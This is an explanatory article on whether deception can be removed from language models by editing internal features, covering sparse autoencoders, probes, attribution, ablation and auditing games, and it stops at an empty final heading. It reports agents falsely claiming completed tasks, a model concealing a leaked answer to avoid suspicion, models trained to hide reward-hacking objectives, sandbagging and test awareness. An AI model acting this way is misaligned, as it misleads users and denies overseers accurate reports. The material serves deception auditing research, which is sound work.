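# Removing deception from an AI model by editing its internal features

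## What a feature is and what the proposed repair would do

Feature editing is a proposed way to remove an unwanted behaviour, such as deception, from an AI model by directly changing the numbers it computes with. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by giving it different instructions or training it further on examples of good conduct. Feature editing comes from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and applies mainly to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents.

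The repair would have to prevent the kind of deception recorded in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDecept* tested nine language models on everyday errands in simulated applications, with obstacles or competing instructions. In one errand, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a text file under the label's filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent's run got the higher task-completion score. In an email clean-up task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A judging model found misleading reports in about 25% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro runs on which it reached a verdict, and in none of the runs by Anthropic's Claude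 Opus 5.

Suppose an auditor has to fix the agent that forged the label. The auditor examines the model's internal state during the false reports and finds a feature, roughly an internal signal for one concept, that is active when the model misreports a failure and inactive when it reports one accurately. The auditor deletes the feature and has the agent repeat the errands. This time the reports are honest, so the auditor certifies the model. Each step uses a real technique, but it is much less clear whether the steps together repair the model.

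### Activations, features and dictionaries

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. When the model processes a text, it uses the weights to compute another set of numbers, its activations, which change with every token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, much of the information in the activations sits in the residual stream. This is a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At the word "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge", one layer might add the information that this is a structure, and a later layer might add that it is in San Francisco.

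A feature is a direction in the activations that tracks a concept the model represents. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and secrecy corresponded to the direction (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) would then carry secrecy at strength 5, because 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while activations of (4, −3) would carry none. Real residual streams hold thousands of numbers, and researchers suspect that models represent even more concepts than that by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This superposition hypothesis would explain why a single number inside the model often seems to respond to several unrelated things.

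An auditor who already has examples of honest and dishonest text can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. An auditor who does not know what to look for needs a list of candidates, and the standard tool for making one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a latent. The encoder half of the SAE computes how active each latent *i* is, given the activations *x*:

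$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder half then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity, to get an approximation of the original:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ are all numbers that the SAE learns. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

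The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The right-hand term is a penalty for using latents, equal to λ times the sum of their strengths. In the two-number model, suppose the activations are (1.9, 2.4) and the dictionary has three directions: secrecy (0.6, 0.8), apology (1, 0) and invoices (0, 1). Apology at 1.9 plus invoices at 2.4 reproduces the activations exactly, with a penalty of 4.3λ. Secrecy alone, at strength 3, gives (1.8, 2.4), which is slightly wrong but has a penalty of only 3λ. Unless λ is very small, training favours the single latent. The working assumption is that the shorter description also matches how the model represents things.

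In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made this work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

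Nobody can read millions of latents by hand, so another language model usually writes a label for each one, a short description based on the texts that activate it most. It is easy to infer too much from a label. An auditor looking for deception might choose the latent for "secrecy or discreetness" in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but the texts that activate it most strongly mention black-ops teams, a pseudonymous donation and secret court orders, and none shows an assistant misleading its user.

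A latent is an item in the SAE's dictionary, and it may not match a feature, which is something the model itself uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects reasons for caution, one of which is that SAEs reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so an auditor searching the dictionary could miss up to 35% of it.

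Other tools break down a model's internals differently. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, imitates what a layer computes so that researchers can trace links between features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The case against reading single neurons, the model's smallest computing units, also looks weaker than it did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. The auditor's "feature" could therefore be a latent, a probe's direction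 or a few neurons, and deleting it would raise much the same questions.

Deleting a feature can mean a few things too. Steering adds or subtracts the feature's direction while the model runs, and suppressing a feature means steering it downwards. Ablation, which the opening story used, removes the feature's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value.

### What counts as deception

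*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to reach some outcome other than the truth. That definition requires a goal and a victim, but many experiments have neither. In those experiments, the word "deception" covers four rather different things.

The simplest case is a false statement. A model can state a falsehood because it is mistaken, or because it has slipped from intending an action to reporting it as done. Zhang and colleagues sort misleading reports into falsification (a claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out a known fact that belonged in the report) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). They sensibly make no claim about the agent's intent, so the undeleted email threads may have been the result of carelessness, or its equivalent in a language model. In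 such a case, an auditor may be looking for a deception feature that was never there.

Instructed concealment is withholding or misstating something because the prompt says to. Experiments often use it because it is easy to produce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its ramrod-straight posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It is doubtful that anything in the model was trying to fool anyone. *Rift* (2026) uses a bluffing game in which the model has to invent the lie itself, and calls this strategic deception. But the prompt still tells the model to make the user believe something false, so this report counts it as instructed. An edit that stops the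 lying in this game may have removed a disposition to deceive, or it may only have made the model worse at following that instruction.

Strategic deception is misleading someone to reach a goal, without having been told to. This kind of deception worries safety researchers most, because a model capable of it might also behave well for as long as an auditor is watching. Strategic deception is hard to establish. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One test is to make the owner visibly sceptical and see whether the dog changes its approach. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like a dog that has learned that whining opens doors. To show that the model is deceiving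 strategically, an experimenter has to vary what it has reason to believe about its target and check that its behaviour changes accordingly.

A model also needs to represent lying to understand text about deception, such as a crime novel, a fraud report or a warning about a scam. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing this knowledge of lies with lying. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained the probes in *AgentDecept* on the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it read transcripts of agents at work. On Gemini's runs, the falsification probe scored 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even though GLM-4.7-Flash was only reading Gemini's lies. Deleting the probe's direction from GLM-4.7-Flash could remove its ability to notice a false report, and might not make its own reports any truer.

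### Where the proposal came from and who could carry it out

When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results in May 2024, it suggested that such techniques might one day be used to monitor models for behaviour such as deceiving the user, to steer them towards better outcomes, or to remove dangerous subject matter entirely. It suggested removal only for dangerous subject matter, not for deception. Templeton and colleagues added that steering might make deception less likely, and in their small demonstration they got an honest answer by turning features up, not by deleting one. They also wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. The idea that an auditor could delete a feature and then certify the model therefore goes well beyond what the researchers proposed.

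Sharkey and colleagues treat monitoring and control as separate problems. The difference matters for the repair because an edit needs to be more precise than a monitor. If a monitor flags both features that merely recognise deception and mechanisms that cause it, an investigator can sort out the false alarms afterwards. An edit would remove both, leaving nothing to sort out later. Sharkey and colleagues also doubt that interpretability's advantage lies in controlling behaviour, since most of machine learning already works on that.

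The large laboratories have since moved towards the more modest uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar turn at Anthropic, towards monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and towards root-cause analysis of unwanted behaviour, which is the first half of the auditor's job.

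An auditor here may be a team at the developer, an outside evaluator such as Apollo Research, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In practice, they differ in how much access they have to the model. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies can catch a model in a lie, but editing a feature requires the weights, or at least a way to change activations while the model runs. According to Anthropic's announcement, ordinary users of its models cannot do this. Outside auditors of a closed model need the developer's cooperation to edit its features. If the model is open-weight, anyone can make the edit or undo it.

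Anthropic has already done the diagnostic part on one of its own models. The system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode from an earlier version of that model. The task put some database records off limits because they contained the answer. The model ran an overly broad search that returned the answer anyway, apparently by accident. It then submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". SAE latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this, but no worrying latents had been active during the search. This is about as close as published work comes to the auditor's starting position, in which a cover-up is known and plausible features were active when it happened.

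### Five things that must hold

The certificate is useful only if five conditions all hold: the feature can be found, it causes the behaviour, the edit is specific, the edit is complete, and the auditor can verify that it succeeded. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, which they surely are not, the repair would work about a third of the time.

A search for a feature can fail because the SAE's dictionary doesn't contain it. In another Mythos Preview episode, written descriptions of the activations suggested over many tokens that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, but the SAE had no matching latent. Anthropic's team was inclined to trust the descriptions and suspected that the SAE was too small.

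A feature that is active during a lie may not be causing it. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated features to see which ones affected the answer, "Sacramento". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California, a necessary step in the reasoning, ranked 97th by activity. An auditor who deletes the most active feature during a false report could easily remove one that did little to produce it.

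Specificity is the degree to which an edit changes only the target behaviour. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* expresses the hope of changing a model's behaviour "in a very precise way". Whether this is possible depends on how the model is structured. A secrecy feature might also help the model keep a user's password private or explain how a phishing email works. Sharkey and colleagues raise the possibility that capabilities belong to large, overlapping mechanisms that can't be cleanly separated.

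Completeness is how fully the edit removes the behaviour across all situations, including after further training. An agent that no longer forges the return label may still misreport a failed payment. Unlearning, the attempt to make models forget hazardous knowledge, is a discouraging precedent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

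Checking whether the repair worked is harder than running the errands again. The auditor needs cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have enough of either for strategic deception. The model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes, internally or explicitly, that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this, mostly unstated, in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in automated audits, compared with about 0.3% of turns in a sample of the company's own everyday use. If the edited model reports honestly in the auditor's test, the cause could therefore be either the edit or the model's awareness of being tested.

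## How auditors look for the features behind a behaviour

An auditor investigating the forged return label has a transcript of the lie, access to the model's activations and perhaps an SAE with millions of latents. Nobody can test every latent, so the auditor needs a shortlist. Methods for making one differ mainly in whether they require a word for the behaviour, examples of it, an earlier copy of the model, or a prompt that sometimes triggers it.

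### Searching by label and by prompt

The easiest method is to search the list of labels for "deception", which takes minutes and requires no examples. But an auditor can learn little from a label about how a latent affects the model's output, and the label depends on which texts the researchers used. Templeton and colleagues used texts from a dataset with no conversations in the user-and-assistant format. In *The Secret Agenda*, latents with deception labels rarely fired when models lied in a game.

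Templeton and colleagues searched mostly with prompts. They gave the model a text about the concept, listed the most active latents and used the latents' labels to skim the list. Latents for punctuation or particular words often came out on top. To filter these out, they kept only latents that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a contrasting set. For the forged label, the main set could be runs in which the agent misreports a failure, and the contrasting set could be runs in which the same errand fails and the agent admits it. If only the lying runs mention a text file, though, a latent for text files will also pass the filter.

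The contrasting set matters especially for deception, because a latent can fire on stories about lying but not when the model itself lies. A latent that tracks talk of deception fires on the alibis, suspects and accusations in a crime novel, but the agent's email to the friend contains nothing like them. The email reads like any other with an attachment, and is misleading only because the original label was unreadable several steps earlier. The model may not represent the mismatch as deception, and may represent only that the task is finished. Models also represent deception when they only read about it, so an auditor needs honest runs that discuss lying as well as dishonest runs that never mention it.

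Sometimes one latent covers both the concept and the act. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on both discussions of security vulnerabilities and vulnerable code. When they forced it to five times its maximum activity, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote code with a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. This is encouraging, but a false report differs from vulnerable code in that its flaw usually isn't visible in the text.

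### Subtracting honest answers from deceptive ones

An auditor with plenty of examples can look for a direction behind the behaviour without a dictionary. They average the model's activations over the deceptive answers and over the honest ones, then subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. In the two-number model from the previous section, suppose deceptive answers average (4, 5) and honest ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which points the same way as the secrecy direction, (0.6, 0.8). The auditor can steer with this direction or check which latents lie close to it.

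The difference includes everything that separates the two groups, so if the deceptive answers are also longer, the direction will partly track length. Templeton and colleagues tried this subtraction with the same few examples they had used to find latents. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where steering with the latent had worked. They note that the method may work better with more data.

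More data removes chance correlations, but it can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example. A model has two internal numbers that are always equal, and its output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first number predicts the output perfectly, which suggests that raising that number by one would raise the output by one. But raising it alone does nothing. Ordinary activations could never reveal this, because the two numbers are equal in all of them. Correlations and differences of averages can't reveal it either, however many examples the auditor collects.

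### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Sometimes the misbehaviour appears after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and the auditor still has the earlier model. The auditor then runs both models on the same prompts and shortlists the latents whose average activity changed most. Next, the auditor steers with each shortlisted latent and has another language model grade the answers.

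OpenAI's researchers used this procedure to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain that its main weakness is that the latents whose activity changes most may not cause the behaviour. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses the change in activity only as the first of three stages, to narrow a dictionary of more than 60,000 latents before looking for the ones that cause the behaviour.

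The comparison could mislead. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of bad medical answers, latents for medical vocabulary and a confident tone may rise the most, because every example contains both. When researchers tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, latents related to misalignment rose, but many of them also rose, though less, in a copy fine-tuned on good medical advice.

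The comparison can also miss a cause, because fine-tuning might leave a latent's activity unchanged but make later layers respond to it more strongly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the method to do worse after broader fine-tuning, when the model learns many things at once. The method also doesn't help if the earlier copy of the model was already deceptive in the same way.

### Attribution: estimating what a latent contributed

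Dupre la Tour and Mossing propose a search that needs only one model. The auditor takes a prompt and a completion $C$ that shows the bad behaviour, and estimates for each latent how much less likely $C$ would be without it.

"Without" here means mean ablation. Let $a_t$ be the activations at a middle layer at token $t$ of the prompt, and let $d_i$ be the direction of latent $i$, with length 1. The dot product $a_t \cdot d_i$ is the amount of that direction in the activations. Mean ablation replaces it with $\bar{a} \cdot d_i$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a large range of prompts, and leaves everything else alone. The effect on the completion is

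$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L\big(a_t + [(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i]\, d_i\big) - L(a_t)$$

where $L$ is the log-loss of $C$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If $\Delta L$ is positive, ablation makes the bad completion less likely, so the latent was promoting it.

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and OpenAI's SAE typically has about two million. Instead, the auditor computes the gradient $g_t$, a list of numbers that gives the slope of $L$ with respect to each number in $a_t$. One backward pass, the calculation that developers also use in training, produces the gradients for all the prompt's tokens at once. The slope along the latent's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$, and ablation moves the activations along that direction by $(\bar{a} - a_t) \cdot d_i$. Multiplying slope by distance gives the attribution:

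$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) \approx (\Delta L)_{i,t}$$

The minus sign is there because ablation moves the latent from $a_t$ to $\bar{a}$, while the bracket gives the change in the opposite direction. Suppose a latent has strength 5 on some token, its average is 1, and the slope is −0.2. Then δ = −(−0.2) × (5 − 1) = 0.8, so ablating the latent there would raise the log-loss by about 0.8 and cut the probability of the completion to about 45% of its former value. A latent can score highly only if it is unusually active on the prompt and the completion is sensitive to it. The auditor averages δ over the tokens of the prompt.

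Used on its own, δ would also pick out latents that help with grammar, since these make almost any fluent answer more likely. So the auditor samples another completion of the same prompt, $C'$, without the bad behaviour, and subtracts its attribution. The two completions share a prompt, so the activations in the formula are the same for both and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

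Here $g'_t$ is the gradient for $C'$. If the slope for the good completion in the example is −0.15, its attribution is 0.6 and the difference is only 0.2. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this difference over many pairs, 35 in one case study and 148 in another, and test the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering. In both studies, these 100 included more latents that could change the behaviour than a before-and-after comparison found.

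To use the method on the forged label, an auditor could restart the agent many times from the moment it found the attachment unreadable, then pair runs in which it forged a label with runs in which it admitted the problem. This works only if the agent sometimes does each, because a model that always lies in some situation leaves no honest completion to subtract. The auditor could write one by hand, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on completions that the model itself produced. The formula also scores latents only on the prompt's tokens, so a latent that becomes active halfway through the lie gets no score unless the auditor restarts the agent from a later point.

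The approximation fails when the slope changes a lot between the latent's current strength and its average. Suppose the latent's effect follows an S-shaped curve and the latent is strong enough to be on the flat part at the top. The slope there is close to zero, so δ is too, and the auditor rules the latent out, even though ablating it would have moved it down the steep part and might have changed the answer. Integrated gradients handles this by averaging the slope at several points between the two strengths, which takes more compute. The method doesn't help when either of two latents is enough to produce the lie, because ablating only one changes nothing, so even the exact calculation gives both a score of zero.

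Still, attribution is better than activity at identifying the latents with the largest ablation effects. In the Kobe Bryant sentence, Templeton and colleagues found that eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat cherry-picked.

### An auditing game

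To test searches like these, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It was a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test auditing methods on it. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing about fifty biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a collection of habits.

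Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, three had the weights and the training data, and the fourth could only send prompts through an API. Only the three teams with full access found the objective. They used SAEs, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, and the documents about reward-model biases revealed the objective. The result therefore doesn't show that SAEs would have been enough on their own. The SAE in the interpretability audit had also been trained on the invented documents, an advantage that most auditors wouldn't have. The teams had to diagnose the problem but not fix it.

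Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives somewhat better evidence on which tools help, because AI agents can play the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic developed the agents on this game, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

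In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. Simple methods that relied on the model's replies failed to expose its objective. The team then used an SAE trained on the original Llama, added up each latent's activity at the start of the assistant's turn, and inspected the twenty latents with the highest totals. One was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or reminding the user to vote. In the original Llama, the same latent responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so a search by label would probably have missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether finding this latent would have led an auditing team to the hidden objective.

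A small independent follow-up on this replica looked for latents linked to concealment itself. It used 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that hid the objective and one that revealed it, and compared the activity of 65,536 latents between the two sets of answers. It reports 43 latents that differed after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, though one of the five it lists does not meet the study's own threshold. One of the 43 was most active on phrases like "As an AI language model", and another on compliments like "That's an excellent question". These latents could reflect only habits of evasive writing, and removing them might produce an equally evasive answer without the compliment.

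The follow-up also ran the same answers through the original Llama, which hadn't been trained to conceal anything. One of the weaker candidates differed even more there, so it was probably responding to the wording. Another differed only in the model trained to conceal, which makes it a better candidate. The follow-up didn't steer or ablate any of these latents, so it doesn't show whether they cause the concealment.

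The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own auditing game on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Probes and SAEs helped identify sandbagging but could be fragile and easily confused.

### Tracing links between features

The searches described so far each produce a list of features. With a transcoder, researchers can also trace how features affect each other. They choose a prompt and a word of the model's answer, replace parts of the model's layers with the transcoder's imitation, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the chosen word. They then remove the weak links, which leaves a graph from the prompt to the answer. They can check the graph by suppressing a group of features.

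Anthropic's researchers used a transcoder with 10 million features to study the original auditing-game model. A feature for the reward-model biases was active on all 100 short messages they tried in chat format, but on only one of the same messages without that format. An auditor who subtracted feature activity on ordinary chats from activity on chats with biased answers could easily have cancelled this feature out. Attribution doesn't require activity to differ between good and bad completions, so it would have had a better chance of finding the feature.

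Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the model following a poem with a rhyme about the task from about 48% to 12%. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but most of the influence towards that word bypassed the bias features. Training had apparently also taught the model to add chocolate to recipes out of habit. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph revealed a second route to "Chocolate" that a ranked list of features could have hidden.

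Tracing is laborious, and each graph explains only one step of one answer. The researchers also say that they published cases where the method worked, and that in many others they couldn't work out what the model was doing.

### Finding a feature and knowing where to edit

Finding where a model stores or processes something does not necessarily tell an auditor where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear sign of this. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They located facts with causal tracing. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", for instance, they added noise to the words "The Space Needle", which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. Separately,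 they edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers.

If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best at the layers where restoring activations helped most. But the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was close to zero at most layers, and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Erasing facts, which is closer to the auditor's repair, gave similar results. Across all the kinds of edit tested, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

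Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at others. They still think causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but they treat where to edit it as a separate question. Their result doesn't transfer directly to deception features, because they traced activations and edited weights, whereas an auditor who ablates a latent changes the same activations that the search examined. Their edits also succeeded at nearly every layer, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict.

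*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) raises a related doubt about a method that made a model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Steering these heads worked far better than steering random ones, but that doesn't settle whether the behaviour comes from them. Steering directions estimated from heads where probes do badly could be very noisy, which would make edits there less effective wherever the behaviour comes from.

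It is more practical to estimate the effect of the particular edit the auditor plans to make. Guo and colleagues tested this on four small open models with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When ablating a single latent had any effect, gradient-based estimates predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. The probes scored low partly because they read only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as a miss. The gradient estimates remained reliable for moderate steering but became unreliable at five times a latent's maximum activity, the strength that produced the buffer overflow in Claude 3 Sonnet. For an edit that large, the auditor has to make the change and observe its effect.

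## How a feature is edited, and the arithmetic of the edit

After choosing a direction, an auditor must choose how to edit it. Most edits move the residual stream along that direction and differ mainly in how far they move it. Changing a single direction can strongly alter a trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token and $d$ the feature's direction, with length 1, so that $h \cdot d$ is the amount of the feature present at that token.

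### Steering and clamping

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A negative α suppresses the feature. Suppose the residual stream at one token is $h = (2, 3, 6)$, and the secrecy feature has direction $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The token's secrecy is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Steering with α = −5 changes the residual stream to (−1, −1, 6), which lowers the secrecy to −1.4. The edit subtracts 5 regardless of the starting amount, so a token with no secrecy ends up at −5. The effect of a negative amount on later layers is often unclear.

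In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) measured how a harmless behaviour responds to α. When asked for things like a message with an unkind premise, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes replied with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average activations just before these questions and just before other replies, and added multiples of that direction at layer 40 of 80. Without steering, the model asked a clarifying question on 40% of the 50 test prompts. The rate fell to 0% at α = −12 and rose to 86% at α = 12, changing steadily in between, and the answers stayed fluent. The residual stream at that layer had a median length of 12.1, so at these extremes the added vector was about as long as the one it changed.

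Clamping sets an SAE latent to a chosen value $c$. Templeton and colleagues split the activations $x$ into the SAE's reconstruction and its reconstruction error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back untouched. All the other latents cancel out, which leaves

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Dropping the error would also have deleted everything the dictionary failed to capture. But the error can contain some of the concept too. In the earlier two-number model, the secrecy latent had strength 3 on the activations (1.9, 2.4) and reconstructed them as (1.8, 2.4). Clamping it to zero leaves the error, (0.1, 0), which still has a component of 0.06 along the secrecy direction. Clamping to zero also does nothing on tokens where the encoder already sets the latent to zero, even if the activations point partly along its direction.

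Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its normal range to get an interesting effect, and typically tried values up to ten times its maximum in either direction. They suspect such values are needed because related features tend to be active together, while the edit changes only one. At a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

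"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet was given a program with a misspelt variable name while a latent for code errors was clamped to −5 times its maximum. The model predicted the output that the program would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, the same edit made the model rewrite the program correctly. An auditor who suppresses a deception latent could likewise either fix the problem or only stop the model from reacting to it.

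### Ablation

Zero ablation removes however much of the feature is present:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

In the three-number example, the edit subtracts 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.16, 2.88, 0) and leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 6). The remaining secrecy is 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.

Now suppose the model uses the direction $e = (1, 0, 0)$ for something useful, such as keeping a user's password private. The cosine between $d$ and $e$, which measures how closely they point the same way, is 0.6. Before the edit the token carries the useful concept at 2, and afterwards at −0.16. Taking the dot product of the ablation formula with $e$ gives the change for any other direction of length 1:

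$$h' \cdot e - h \cdot e = -(h \cdot d)(d \cdot e)$$

Here the change is −3.6 × 0.6 = −2.16. The change is large when the token carries a lot of the deleted feature and the two directions overlap. With a cosine of 0.05 instead of 0.6, it would be only −0.18. If a model represents its concepts as directions at nearly right angles to each other, as the superposition hypothesis says, one ablation could cause thousands of these small changes.

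Ablation can change a reading without doing damage. If earlier layers had written only secrecy, at strength 5, the residual stream would be (3, 4, 0), and a layer reading password privacy along $e$ would get 3, although no earlier layer had written any password privacy. Ablation would remove this false reading. The formula gives the size of the change, but only tests of the model's behaviour can show whether the change does harm.

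Ablating $d$ can affect even a concept at right angles to it, because transformers usually rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. The vector (2, 3, 6) has length 7, so after rescaling to length 1 its third number is 6/7, or about 0.86. Ablation leaves the original third number at 6 but shortens the vector to about 6, so the rescaled third number rises to almost 1. The next layer therefore reads that concept about 17% more strongly.

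Zero may also be an unusual amount of the feature. If ordinary text carries secrecy at 1 on average, later layers have learned to work with values around 1. Mean ablation, the edit whose effect attribution estimates, moves the feature to that average, $\bar{a} \cdot d$:

$$h' = h - \big(h \cdot d - \bar{a} \cdot d\big)\, d$$

With $\bar{a} \cdot d = 1$, the edit subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (0.44, 0.92, 6), so the useful concept falls to 0.44 instead of −0.16. The result depends on which texts the auditor averages over. An average over transcripts full of false reports could leave much of the feature in place.

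Jalal-Kamali also ablated the clarifying-question direction at all 80 layers of Llama. The rate of clarifying questions fell from 42% to 18% on the first half of the prompts and from 46% to 10% on the second. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most answers but barely changed the rate. Steering at a single layer with α = −12 had a stronger effect, reducing the rate to zero on the first half. This is probably because ablation only sets the activation's component along the direction to zero, while steering can make it negative.

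An auditor who knows which useful direction is at risk can protect it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, did this when removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so removing it alone made the model less safe. Their edit moves only along the part of $d$ that is at right angles to whatever they want to keep. In the example, that part is $u = d - (d \cdot e)\,e = (0, 0.8, 0)$, and the edit is

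$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u$$

This gives (2, −1.5, 6). Secrecy is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the useful concept is still 2. But this edit moves the vector by 4.5 instead of 3.6, and it does more damage to any concept that depends on the second number. The required move grows as the directions for secrecy and the useful concept get closer, and if they coincide, the edit is impossible.

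### Writing the edit into the weights

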